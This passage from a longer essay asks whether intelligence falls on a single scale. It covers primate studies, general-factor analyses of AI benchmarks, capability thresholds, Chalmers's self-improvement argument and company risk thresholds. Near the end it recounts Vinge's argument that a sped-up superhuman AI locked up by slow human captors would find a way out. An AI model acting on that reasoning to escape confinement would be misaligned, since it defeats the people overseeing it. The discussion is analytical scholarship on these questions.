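A general factor in mice shows that some mice are better all-round learners than others. Ranking mice below chimpanzees on a single scale requires comparing species, and the evidence that species fall into a single order is weaker.

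In a 2006 meta-analysis, Robert Deaner and colleagues found support for an overall ranking of primates, in which some genera tended to do better than others across many kinds of task. But correlations between species can have causes other than intelligence. For example, a species that adapts well to laboratory life may do better on everything. *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, a study of cotton-top tamarins, says it is unclear whether the correlations across primate species come from shared mental mechanisms or from spurious sources, and recommends studying the differences within a species in detail.

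*A Modular Mind?* compared individual animals from seven primate species on several kinds of task. If some species were simply more intelligent than others, an animal's species would predict its performance on all of them. Species differences in overall performance explained 17 per cent of the variance. Differences in which kinds of task each species did well on explained another 17 per cent. Spider monkeys, for instance, were much better than the other six species on one group of tasks. The remaining 66 per cent of the variance was unexplained.

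The Primate Cognition Test Battery, a standard set of tasks about objects and other individuals, has produced similar results. *The lemur baseline* used it to compare three species of lemur with four species of monkey and ape. Apes and baboons did better than lemurs on tasks about space. On social tasks the lemurs did as well as the others, and on those testing whether an animal understands what others know or intend, the great apes did worse than every other species except mouse lemurs. An orangutan's brain is more than two hundred times the size of a mouse lemur's, so if brain size fixed a species' place on a single scale, orangutans should have clearly outperformed mouse lemurs on every type of task.

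Even the human advantage over apes varies across these tasks. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* describes earlier experiments in which great apes and young children did about equally well on problems about physical objects and differed only on social ones. Adult humans would do far better than apes at most physical problems too, but the result suggests that social learning may account for much of the human advantage, which is hard to show on a single scale of intelligence.

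In 1969, William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell warned psychologists against placing species in a single line. Researchers compared a fish, a rat, a monkey and a person as if they were steps on one ladder, although evolution branches and none of these living species descends from another. Like Kelly's similar argument about evolution, theirs still allows species to be ranked on a particular measure, but it removes one reason to expect the measures to agree.

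The psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that non-human animals don't differ in intelligence. An animal may fail a test because it can't see the picture properly or doesn't want the reward, and we can easily mistake that for a lack of understanding. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, call these factors contextual variables and partly agree with Macphail. They think no non-human vertebrate has a kind of intelligence that the others lack. But they accept differences of degree, mainly in how much a researcher has to adjust the conditions before a species succeeds. Species could be loosely ranked this way, but the ranking would partly reflect how well each one suits psychologists' experiments.

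### AI models compared with one another

The general factor is clearest in AI models. Epoch AI now combines 41 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into its Epoch Capabilities Index, which would be a poor summary if the benchmarks ranked models very differently. To see how far they agree, Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on each pair of benchmarks and ignore the size of the gaps. Across 17 benchmarks (15 according to its notes on method), the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two maths tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

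*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75 per cent of the variance. This fits Epoch AI's result well, since the first component of ten tests with correlations of 0.73 would explain about 76 per cent. Both figures are well above the usual range for people.

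The general factor doesn't explain everything, even among AI models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used a different set of benchmarks with many missing scores, the first component explained about half the variance. The second component was much smaller, at the edge of statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at long tasks on a computer and comparatively poor at vision and advanced maths. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

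The post then describes two possible worlds that would explain why one component captures so much. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability controls how well a model does at everything, so improving it improves the whole model. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers pay to improve them all at once because customers want all of them. Similarly, rich hospitals tend to have both better scanners and better surgeons, although buying a scanner doesn't improve anyone's surgery. The benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

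Spearman's g corresponds to the deep world, but Thomson's explanation doesn't match the contingent world, where abilities needn't share any parts. The post treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic worked hard on coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced maths as a result. The heavy spending on specialised training data is also evidence for it, though not decisive, since training on one task might still help with others. In the deep world, high scores on today's benchmarks would be a good reason to expect a new model to score highly on an unfamiliar task, but in the contingent world they would be much weaker evidence if nobody had paid to improve performance on that task.

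Model size is another possible cause. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined models' scores on 19 reasoning tasks. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for model size, measured roughly by number of parameters. So part of the general factor comes from large models being better than small ones at most tasks, but a good part remains.

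Kearns also found that one factor dominated in the original analysis, with 72 per cent of the variance that the factors jointly explained, but a new statistical model produced two large factors, with 41 and 36 per cent. The new model took account of the AI models' size and transformed their scores with an S-shaped curve, which stretches the gaps near 0 and 100 per cent. The transformation caused almost all of the change, since it gave 41 and 37 per cent on its own. Whether these AI models have one main ability or two therefore depends on how we mark the tests, just as weighted totals do.

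### Old and new models in one sample

If children aged five to fifteen took a reading test and a long-jump test, the scores would be strongly correlated, because older children read better and jump further. Among ten-year-olds alone, the correlation might disappear. Release date has the same effect in most studies of AI models, since newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with results from a wide range of release dates will tend to show higher correlations. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test.

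Krakauer tried to separate the general factor from the effect of models improving over time. His data cover 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, with 42 per cent of the possible scores filled in. Nineteen of the models had results on all five of the benchmarks he used most, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition maths, programming and advanced science. The first component captured 90 per cent of the variance in these models' scores. It still captured 77 per cent after he removed the steady improvement over time from each benchmark, so pooling old and new models had inflated the general factor but hadn't created it.

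He also calculated the first component separately for successive generations of models, using the four benchmarks other than advanced science.

| Release dates of the models | Number of models | Variance captured by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

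Krakauer interprets this as the rise and fall of a general factor. In his account, the factor peaked when every company was following the same recipe of larger models and more data, so the models differed mainly in how far each company had taken it. Companies then began to specialise, and some trained their models to reason at length before answering. In the latest group of models, a second component appears to separate those that search deeply for an answer from those that mostly recall one.

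The sample is much too small to support the last step. Krakauer himself says that four models on four tests are too few even for his shuffling method. When he shuffled the scores of seven models on the same tests, the first component explained at least 64 per cent of the variance in one shuffle in twenty, and 64 per cent is the figure he reports for the final group. Shuffling the scores of only four models would produce a figure that high more often. The 64 per cent is compatible with no general factor, or with a strong one that a few unusual models obscured.

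The earlier fall is better supported. With the science benchmark included, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance for seven models up to March 2024 and 77 per cent for the next seven. In both groups, a general factor was statistically significant and a second factor was not. But seven models per group is very few, and swapping one or two might change the difference a good deal. When Krakauer adds each new model to all the earlier ones and recalculates, the first component's share on the four benchmarks never drops below 90 per cent, which shows how easily a pooled sample can hide a recent change.

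Krakauer also subtracts the general factor and finds that most of the remaining correlations between tests are negative. He concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others, but this doesn't follow. With five tests of nearly equal weight, the remainders of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero, so if some are positive, others must be negative. That alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer reports −0.24. The correlations that stay positive are more informative. Competition maths still correlates with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming, so there seem to be groups of related abilities beneath the general factor.

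### People and AI models together

Even a very strong general factor among models wouldn't be enough to rank a model against a person. Suppose three people and three models take two tests and get these made-up scores.

| Test-taker | Picture puzzles | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 80 | 20 |
| Person 2 | 90 | 30 |
| Person 3 | 100 | 40 |
| Model 1 | 20 | 80 |
| Model 2 | 30 | 90 |
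| Model 3 | 40 | 100 |

The two abilities have a correlation of 1 among the people and also among the models, so a single general factor captures all the differences within each group. But when we pool the two groups, the correlation is about −0.86, because the people are good at puzzles and the models at science. No person or model dominates any member of the other group.

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that g describes a sample from a population and doesn't measure how general any one agent is. The ability scores that psychologists calculate with standard statistical models are also relative to the population that supplied the data, so we can't properly compare them with scores from another population, even if both groups took the same tests.

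A general factor also leaves out abilities that everyone in the group has. Nearly all adults can recognise a chair in a cluttered room, so this skill hardly contributes to the differences between them or to their g. It would matter a great deal if we compared them with a machine that couldn't do it.

Haznitrama and colleagues found this sort of mismatch between people and models within a single task. Eleven people and ten models searched for tokens hidden in boxes, trying not to reopen boxes they had already ruled out, and were scored from 0 to 1. People's main difficulty was remembering. They scored 0.88 from memory on a hard version with pictures, and about 0.98 across all the versions when they could see a record of their past moves. The models always had the full record, yet several scored close to zero on the hard picture version. OpenAI's GPT-5 had difficulty using information it already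 had. In one comparison, its score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that repeated information in the pictures.

Only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, tended to do worse on the versions of the tests that people found hard. Still, the models' overall scores on these psychological tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on ordinary benchmarks. A researcher who looked only at the models would have seen a strong general factor and missed the difference from people. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better with pictures.

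The most direct test so far is a four-axis version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from September 2026, which puts people and AI models into the same analysis. The analysis first used a single axis. In Epoch AI's equation, a higher capability score means a higher expected result on every benchmark, so the equation can't represent two test-takers who each beat the other at something, as people and models do. Ordinary people got 99.9 per cent on a benchmark of picture puzzles called VPCT. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions with four possible answers each, highly educated people from other fields got 22 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, while the best model got 94.6 per cent. Placing people and models on one axis required dropping eight benchmarks that people find easy.

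The four-axis version keeps those benchmarks and replaces the single capability score with a weighted sum of four abilities:

expected score = floor + (1 − floor) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The four θs are a test-taker's abilities, and the a's are positive weights for how much each ability counts on a given benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty is d, σ is the same S-shaped curve as before, and the floor is the score from guessing, such as 0.25 when there are four options. Because the abilities are added together, a strong one can make up for a weak one. The makers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation didn't converge.

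Four axes predicted results that the makers had held back far better than one axis did. The difference was about 1,000 units on a logarithmic measure of predictive accuracy, with a standard error of 33. They named the axes after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each one:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people, late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract picture puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
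| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics; advanced maths | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks such as programming projects and paid remote work | About level with skilled non-specialists |
| Legacy question answering | Older reading and general-knowledge tests | Unknown, because nobody had tested the newest models |

Every model since 2023, including those that nobody would have trusted to do research, scores above every human group on the science axis. The benchmarks reward knowing facts from a whole field, and even chemists with doctorates got only 43 per cent on one of the chemistry sets. A high score on this axis is therefore evidence of wide recall more than of skill at doing science.

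The exact axes are also uncertain. The average test-taker had results on only about six benchmarks, and 94 per cent of the possible scores were missing. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced two different sets of axes. The researchers therefore assumed that each new model in a series is probably better than the one before, and they required experts to be at least as good as non-experts at every skill. The second assumption fills a gap in the data, because non-experts had mostly taken the easy tests and experts the hard ones, but it means the analysis can't be used to test whether experts really are better all round. Even with these assumptions, four runs out of ten placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below average people on fluid intelligence.

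Some of the human scores also rest on limited data. The 99.9 per cent on VPCT comes from three volunteers. The human score on FrontierMath, a set of advanced maths problems, counts every problem solved by any of several teams, which had forty people in total. Better human data could move the groups a long way, but it is unlikely to remove the basic conflict, because no plausible correction would raise 22 per cent on the science questions to 95.

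The makers expect the best models to reach expert level on fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and to pass the top human performers by mid-2028. Both dates assume that progress continues at its recent rate, and the makers saw no sign of a slowdown in the 18 months of results they used. The dates are very uncertain. The 95 per cent ranges extend several years further, and the four runs that placed the human groups differently shift the forecasts by a few months to some years.

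If models surpass every human group on all four axes, they will be better than people at this kind of test, whether or not people and models share a general factor. The ranking would cover only the abilities the benchmarks measure, which include very little of what a lemur or a spider monkey is good at.

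## Whether a threshold of intelligence needs a single scale

People who reject the single scale sometimes go further and dismiss all warnings about machines that pass the human level. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A threshold is a point on a line, as 18 is a point on the line of ages.
2. A threshold of intelligence would therefore be a point on a line that ranks all minds from less to more intelligent.
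3. No such line exists.
4. So "human-level" marks nothing, and a warning about machines that pass it has no content.

The psychologist Steven Pinker comes close to this view. In *Comments on General, Artificial, and Super-Intelligence*, he defends g, the general factor of intelligence, as a measure of how people differ, but considers it "completely irrelevant" to AI and AI safety. He is right that a factor found among people doesn't tell us where to place a machine. But this supports only the claim that intelligence has no single scale, and leaves open whether a threshold needs one.

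Realists about intelligence reply that a single scale does exist. Other replies accept that it doesn't, but deny that a threshold needs one. A threshold might be a boundary in a space of many abilities, or a point on a scale that measures one particular skill. A scale for one skill is much easier to find than one that ranks whole minds.

### Machines larger than people

On 1 April 2017, Garfinkel, Brundage and seven colleagues published a parody of the objection. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* offers seven mock proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a person. In one, they argue that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because it could refer to height, volume, weight or some more complex trait that combines girth with height. They add that there are infinitely many such measures, and that people who predict supersized machines have no particular one in mind. According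 to a footnote, lamp posts exceed human size only "in narrow dimensions". The mock proof concludes that future machines will be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others, "just as they are today".

Other proofs imitate other objections to superhuman AI. In one, people are already universally large because they can stand on one another's shoulders. In another, no machine could be larger than that same machine and a person together.

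Size has no single agreed measure, but a container ship is still larger than a person because it exceeds a person on every measure of size that anyone uses. This relation is called dominance, and it requires only a partial order. The lack of a single scale therefore doesn't rule out a threshold of intelligence. A machine that exceeded people in every ability would be past the human level, however vague "human-level" might be in closer cases.

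The parody doesn't show that machines will ever exceed people on every measure of intelligence, as a ship does on every measure of size. It also doesn't help with cases like the lamp post, which exceeds a person on some measures but not others. Such mixed cases are probably more common among minds than among objects. An object a thousand times heavier than a person is usually bulkier too, while an AI system can be a thousand times better at recalling facts and no better at planning a week's work.

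The order in which a machine gains different abilities can also matter, so a general verdict on its intelligence may not be enough. Movers need to know a crate's width and weight, because it may be too wide for the door or too heavy for the floor, and knowing only that it is large won't help them. One machine might learn to break into computers years before it could foresee the consequences, and another might learn these things in the opposite order. Both might end up better than people at everything, but the years in between could be very different.

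*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a post in the newsletter *AGI Friday*, uses the parody against a reader who had objected that AI is superhuman at chess and arithmetic but a poor employee. The post proposes defining AGI as the point where AI no longer has any such blatant deficiencies. That point may be hard to identify exactly, but so is the day a baby becomes smarter than a chimpanzee. The post concedes that even an adult human isn't smarter than a chimpanzee in every way, and argues instead that people can reshape the world as they like and chimpanzees survive because people let them.

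This second claim is better than the definition it replaces. People passed the important threshold without beating chimpanzees at every mental task, so a machine might pass it without beating people at all of them. But the threshold is now a level of power over the world, and we can't learn from the parody which abilities produce that power.

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who helped with the post, disagreed with it on one point. He expects even very skilled systems to keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb and are bad for the systems themselves. They could learn to avoid many of these weak spots, as people turn on the light when they enter a dark room, but a system attempting something really big would probably run into some of them. He thinks the danger would remain but look weirder than most depictions of it. If he is right, a definition of AGI that requires a system to have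 no blatant deficiencies may never apply to anything.

### A boundary among many abilities

Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level and at about 70 degrees on top of Mount Everest, where the air pressure is lower. The change is sharp, but the temperature at which it happens depends on the pressure. On a graph of temperature against pressure, a curve separates the conditions in which water boils from those in which it doesn't. We can find the curve by experiment without combining temperature and pressure into a single quantity.

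A threshold for minds can work in the same way. Each mind is a point in a space with one dimension for each ability. The threshold is the boundary of the region where a particular result becomes possible, such as running a company unaided. The boundary's position depends on what that result requires.

A hypothetical system is scored on five abilities, with 1 as the level of a typical person. It scores 10 for recalling facts, 3 for calculating, 1.2 for programming, 0.6 for long-term planning and 0.2 for handling objects. There are several ways to decide from these scores whether the system has reached a threshold of intelligence.

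| Rule | Calculation | Result | Compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | lowest of the five | 0.2 | Far below |
| Geometric mean | fifth root of 10 × 3 × 1.2 × 0.6 × 0.2 | about 1.3 | Near, slightly above |
| Arithmetic mean | (10 + 3 + 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 5 | 3.0 | Well above |
| Maximum | highest of the five | 10 | Far above |

So the same system is below, near or far above the human level, depending on the rule. The minimum is right for a job that requires every ability, because the weakest one limits the whole, and the maximum is right if a single outstanding skill is enough. With the two means, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, much more so with the arithmetic mean. If developers doubled the system's recall to 20, its arithmetic mean would rise to 5, but it would be no closer to doing a job that needs all five abilities. If they tripled its score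 for handling objects, the minimum would triple, but the arithmetic mean would only rise from 3 to 3.08.

Suppose a task needs only recall, calculation and programming. The lowest of those three scores is 1.2, so the system can already do the task slightly better than a typical person, despite its difficulty with planning and with picking things up. If the task is an attack on a computer network, waiting to act until the system is human-level by the minimum rule would mean waiting too long.

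Another advantage of the minimum and maximum rules is that we need to know only whether the system is above or below a person at each ability, not by how much. The means depend on the size of the gaps. If we rescored recall so that 10 became 2, nobody's place in the order would change, but the geometric mean would drop to about 0.97 and the system would fall just below the human level.

The choice of abilities matters as much as the choice of rule. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that every definition of human-level AI depends on what somebody considers valuable. OpenAI's charter counts "most economically valuable work", which leaves out much of the unpaid work people do for one another. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar propose testing whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak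 suggested that a machine should go into an ordinary American home and make coffee, while another well-known definition excludes physical tasks. Our imaginary system would fail Wozniak's test but might do well on a definition that ignores physical tasks.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conclude that these choices are political and social as well as technical. That is convincing for a word such as "AGI", which people use to describe what they hope to build, but less convincing for a threshold tied to a particular result. For example, whether a system can make coffee is a matter of fact, even if people disagree about whether making coffee should count as intelligence.

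The forum post *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* recommends dropping the phrase for similar reasons. A dangerous AI doesn't have to be a great composer or art historian, and the phrase may lead readers to think that the danger begins when machines become conscious. A commenter suggests that "human-level" could mean the level of the average person. The reply is that being smarter than half of humanity isn't an obvious jump in risk, any more than reaching an IQ of 95, 107 or 126 would be.

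More ability doesn't always take a system further into the dangerous region. A system that can boil an egg or steal a password, for example, will still be able to after it improves at something else. But a system that plans better may foresee and avoid an accidental disaster that a weaker planner would have caused. The region of profiles that lead to accidents could therefore have both a lower and an upper edge, which a single point on a line from less to more intelligent couldn't represent.

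### An intelligence explosion without intelligence

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restates Good's argument about self-improving machines without a scale of intelligence. He begins with the usual scale, on which "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He accepts that these definitions make no sense unless intelligence can be compared between systems. He also notes that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithm.

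He then replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H, and makes three assumptions:

- G is self-amplifying, which means that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.
- We can create systems that have more G than we do.
- G is correlated with H, a capacity we care about, so that large enough increases in G always bring some increase in H.

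G might be programming ability, and H might be some kind of reasoning. If the assumptions hold, G will grow enormously over successive generations of machines and H will grow with it, unless something prevents the machines from using their abilities. Chalmers calls such obstacles defeaters, and they include wars, energy shortages and a decision not to build the next machine.

Let G(x) be the amount of G that a system x has, and let G′(x) be the highest G of any system that x could create. Suppose people have a G of 1 and can build a machine with a G of 1.1. By the first assumption, a machine with 1.1 times our G has at least 1.1 times our G′, so it can build one with a G of at least 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.21. After n generations, G is at least 1.1ⁿ, which passes 100 at the 49th generation. If H grows a hundredfold only after G grows a thousandfold, that takes 73 generations.

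The argument depends mostly on the assumption of proportionate growth. Chalmers considers the possibility that a 10 per cent improvement leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine would still be better than its maker, but the total improvement would never exceed about 21 per cent. He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle to the growth of G itself. His main reply is that small differences between human designers already seem to produce large differences in what they design. His example is Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This is only weak support, since Turing built on other people's work and we can't infer from one human inventor what the fiftieth generation of machines would do.

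Chalmers's version answers the objection that there is no single scale of intelligence. It needs a threshold only for programming, so we don't have to decide how much programming counts compared with vision or conversation. He also points out that a system far below human level overall could start the process if it could improve itself or design better systems, although he doesn't think it's obvious that such a system will exist. So the threshold might be a certain level of G, whatever the machine's other abilities.

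But his version still has the problem with intervals. His proof compares ratios of G, so it requires a scale on which one system can have 1.1 times the programming ability of another, and nobody has a natural unit for that. If we know only which of two systems is the better programmer, we can tell that each generation beats the last, but not whether the improvements lead to something enormous or add up to 21 per cent.

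The argument also leaves open which other abilities would improve. Chalmers writes of "correlation obstacles": programming ability might explode without similar growth in the ability to solve scientific or social problems, wage war or make peace. He gives two reasons to think this is less of a problem than it seems. First, the capacity that grows (G) only has to correlate with the other capacity we care about (H) within some type of system that we could build. Second, even if G doesn't correlate with H, it may correlate with the ability to create systems that have H. For instance, better designers probably aren't always happier, but they might be better at designing happy machines.

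High correlations between the benchmark scores of today's AI models don't settle the matter in Chalmers's favour, since the scores could rise together simply because companies pay to improve many abilities at once. In that case, a machine that rapidly improved its own programming ability might leave its other abilities far behind as soon as that broad investment stopped. Chalmers himself called the strength of these correlations an open question, and it still is.

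### Superhuman without being humanlike

Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, uses savant systems, which mix superhuman and subhuman abilities, to argue against what she calls the Standard View, that researchers will first build a machine that matches a normal person across cognitive tasks, and that this machine will then rapidly improve itself into a superintelligence. She agrees that a superintelligence could be catastrophic if people failed to control it, but she disputes that AI will first pass through a human-level stage.

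She argues that chatbots are already general intelligences, since they combine information from many subjects and from text, sound and pictures. But they aren't "strict AGI", because they don't perform like a normal person. They can produce a ten-page paper in seconds, which no person can do. She also lists failings that normal adults don't have, or don't have in the same form, including made-up answers, a habit of agreeing with the user and occasional wildly erratic behaviour. Her examples come from the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, and the details have changed since then.

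Schneider's main argument doesn't depend on those details. Even if developers eventually corrected all the failings, the machine would still write and recall far faster than any person. It therefore wouldn't be strict AGI unless someone deliberately made it worse, and no company has a reason to do that just to satisfy a definition. A system could go from having serious deficits to having none without ever resembling a person. Schneider warns that if we treat strict AGI as a necessary step, we may miss the development that is "right before our eyes". In Chilson and Schwitzgebel's reading, people waiting for a machine that acts just like us might be caught off guard.

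This is a good argument against using resemblance to people as an alarm. It works even for readers who accept the single scale, but we can't use it to decide when to be alarmed. The system that scored 10, 3, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2 is a savant system, and so is one that scores 10 for recall and 0.2 for everything else. The first can do tasks that combine recall, calculation and programming, while the second is closer to an encyclopedia.

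Schneider groups savant systems and superintelligence under a broader category, "hyperintelligence", and concludes that hyperintelligent machines already exist. On her definitions they do, but the category is so wide that belonging to it is weak evidence of danger. To judge the danger, we would need to know which of a system's abilities are above the human level and what they make possible in combination.

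### When machines passed people

"Human-level" is unclear even for a single task, because people's abilities vary so much. In chess, they range from a beginner's to a world champion's. AI Impacts (2020), a research group that studies AI progress, looked at how long machines took to get from one end of the human range to the other.

| Task | Reached beginner level | Reached top or high human level | Years between |
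|---|---|---|---|
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft, a computer strategy game | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 |
| Naming objects in photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The dates in the table for when machines overtook people depend on the standard used. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. But winning one match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall, so AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the crossing in 2006, when a program called Rybka achieved a higher rating than any human had reached. The starting date for chess is less certain because it comes from a diagram that gives no source. In draughts, the program Chinook became champion in 1994 after six draws with Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because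 he was ill. Chinook never beat him. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) calls the underlying data somewhat unreliable.

Machines took three years to cross the human range for photographs and decades for games, but the range for photographs was much narrower. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people, allowed five guesses per picture, named between 74 and 89 per cent correctly, with a median of 81. The better of two annotators who had studied the categories set the trained level, with an error rate of 5.1 per cent. Nobody devotes a lifetime to this task as grandmasters do to chess. Someone who did might have done better, and machines might then have needed longer to cross the range.

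Even one narrow task can have more than one dimension. Doctors diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the back of the eye. They measure a diagnosis by its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it catches, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, gives averages for eye specialists of 82 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity. The first automatic system, in 1996, had 88.4 and 83.5, so it caught more sick patients but raised more false alarms. Google's system of 2016, at its more sensitive setting, had 97.5 and 93.4.

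Johnson places the first system just below expert level and the second slightly above it. That is reasonable, but by the strict standard of dominance, neither system was better or worse than the average specialist. Dating the crossing therefore requires deciding how many false alarms are worth one missed case. The summary puts the crossing at about ten years, though the dates given are twenty years apart.

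AI can progress slowly through the human range of ability and still pass the best humans suddenly. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, finds that Go programs took more than thirty years to get from beginner to superhuman play. But Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes how they went from never having beaten a professional to being overwhelming world champion in six months. Someone who tracked only whether programs could beat professionals would have seen almost no progress for decades, followed by a sudden jump.

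Freedom to Tinker (2018) describes a typical graph for tasks measured by error rate, such as face recognition. The human error rate is a flat line, and the machine's error rate falls exponentially and crosses it at a time called t*. Each task has its own t*. The machine's curve has no kink at t*, so any important change at that point would come from how people use the machine, such as an employer switching to it.

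These records cover only tasks that machines had mastered by 2020, so they leave out everything machines still did badly. They also mostly concern narrow systems, each built for one task. A general-purpose model can improve at many tasks at once, so more recent crossings might come closer together. Some evidence suggests that they still don't all happen at once. In Epoch AI's four-axis analysis, models overtook people on the science axis years ago but probably still trail experts on fluid intelligence.

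### Thresholds for particular dangers

AI companies now set separate thresholds for separate dangers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, has levels of cybersecurity capability, including "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it could find previously unknown security holes and work out how to use them against "many well-protected systems". It may need suitable tools and access, but not step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to meet this definition.

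Anthropic's safety policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for substantial help with weapons that already exist, and CB-2 for help with new ones. A model could cross CB-1 without crossing CB-2, and neither threshold depends on how well the model can break into computers.

These thresholds don't require anyone to rank minds. OpenAI's cyber definition describes something a model could do to the world, without mentioning the human level. Nobody has to decide whether good programming makes up for poor planning, because a model that plans too badly to carry out the attack won't meet the definition. A company can also attach a specific precaution to each threshold. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and the company's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that OpenAI had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions because the model met the Critical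 threshold.

OpenAI also made a much broader claim at the launch. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reported both that slogan and the cyber rating. Checking the slogan against OpenAI's charter would require a list of economically valuable jobs and a rule for how many count as "most", while checking the rating requires evidence about attacks on computer systems. Someone could reject the slogan completely and still have good reason to worry about the rating.

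Domain thresholds can be useful even though they are still vague. Nobody has said how many systems are "many" or how much protection makes a system "well-protected". On 7 August, before it had finished testing, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had critical capabilities. It treated this as a reason to warn the public and the security community, more than three weeks before it decided that the model had crossed the threshold. A company that acts when it can't rule out a crossing doesn't need to know exactly where the threshold is, but it does need to keep testing. In this case, the company that built the model also announced the result.

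A list of domains can leave out a danger that nobody has thought of. It can also miss dangerous combinations of abilities, because each ability has its own threshold. Suppose a company scores models on breaking into computers and on deceiving people, and acts when either score reaches 1. If stealing a bank's records takes a combined score of 1.5, a model that scores 0.8 on both can do it, but the company won't act. The company will act on a model that scores 1.1 on computers and 0.2 on deception, even though that model can't steal the records. Testers could catch the first model by having it attempt the whole theft in a simulation, provided that somebody had thought of the theft.

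## Running an animal-level mind much faster

The sped-up dog first appeared in an argument about whether people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, replied that this was impractical. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own home, with little access to the outside, by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoners would almost certainly find a way out within a few years of their own time, each of which would last about 32 seconds for the captors.

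Vinge called a mind that is equivalent to a human's but runs faster "weakly superhuman." He guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at that speed would be tens of thousands of years for the mind. A strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours in some deeper way than speed. Vinge found this difference hard to describe, so he illustrated it with a sped-up dog's mind: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

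At a million times normal speed, the dog would live through a thousand years in about 8.8 hours. Vinge doesn't answer his question, but he clearly expects the answer to be no. That seems right for many kinds of insight, though on some tasks speed makes up for a lack of understanding.

### What a speed-up changes

A mind running on a computer passes through a series of states, each produced by the previous state and sensory input. Faster hardware shortens the time between states but doesn't change how one leads to the next. If a sped-up dog receives the same input at every step as an ordinary dog, it will have the same thoughts in the same order and make the same mistakes.

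Speed can still change what a mind achieves, because many tasks have time limits. A chess program that has one second per move usually plays better on a faster computer, since it can look further ahead in that second. The same program would eventually find the better move on a slower computer, but not in time. A program that picks its moves at random would play no better on a faster computer.

Learning complicates the dog's case, because a thousand years of experience would change the dog. Dogs live for about twelve years, so we have to assume that this one doesn't age and lives for more than eighty normal lifetimes. It could learn a great many smells, routes and tricks. But Vinge thought that even a human mind with fixed capacity would run out of room, and that within a few thousand years it would mostly be repeating itself. A dog might reach that state sooner.

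### The shortage of input

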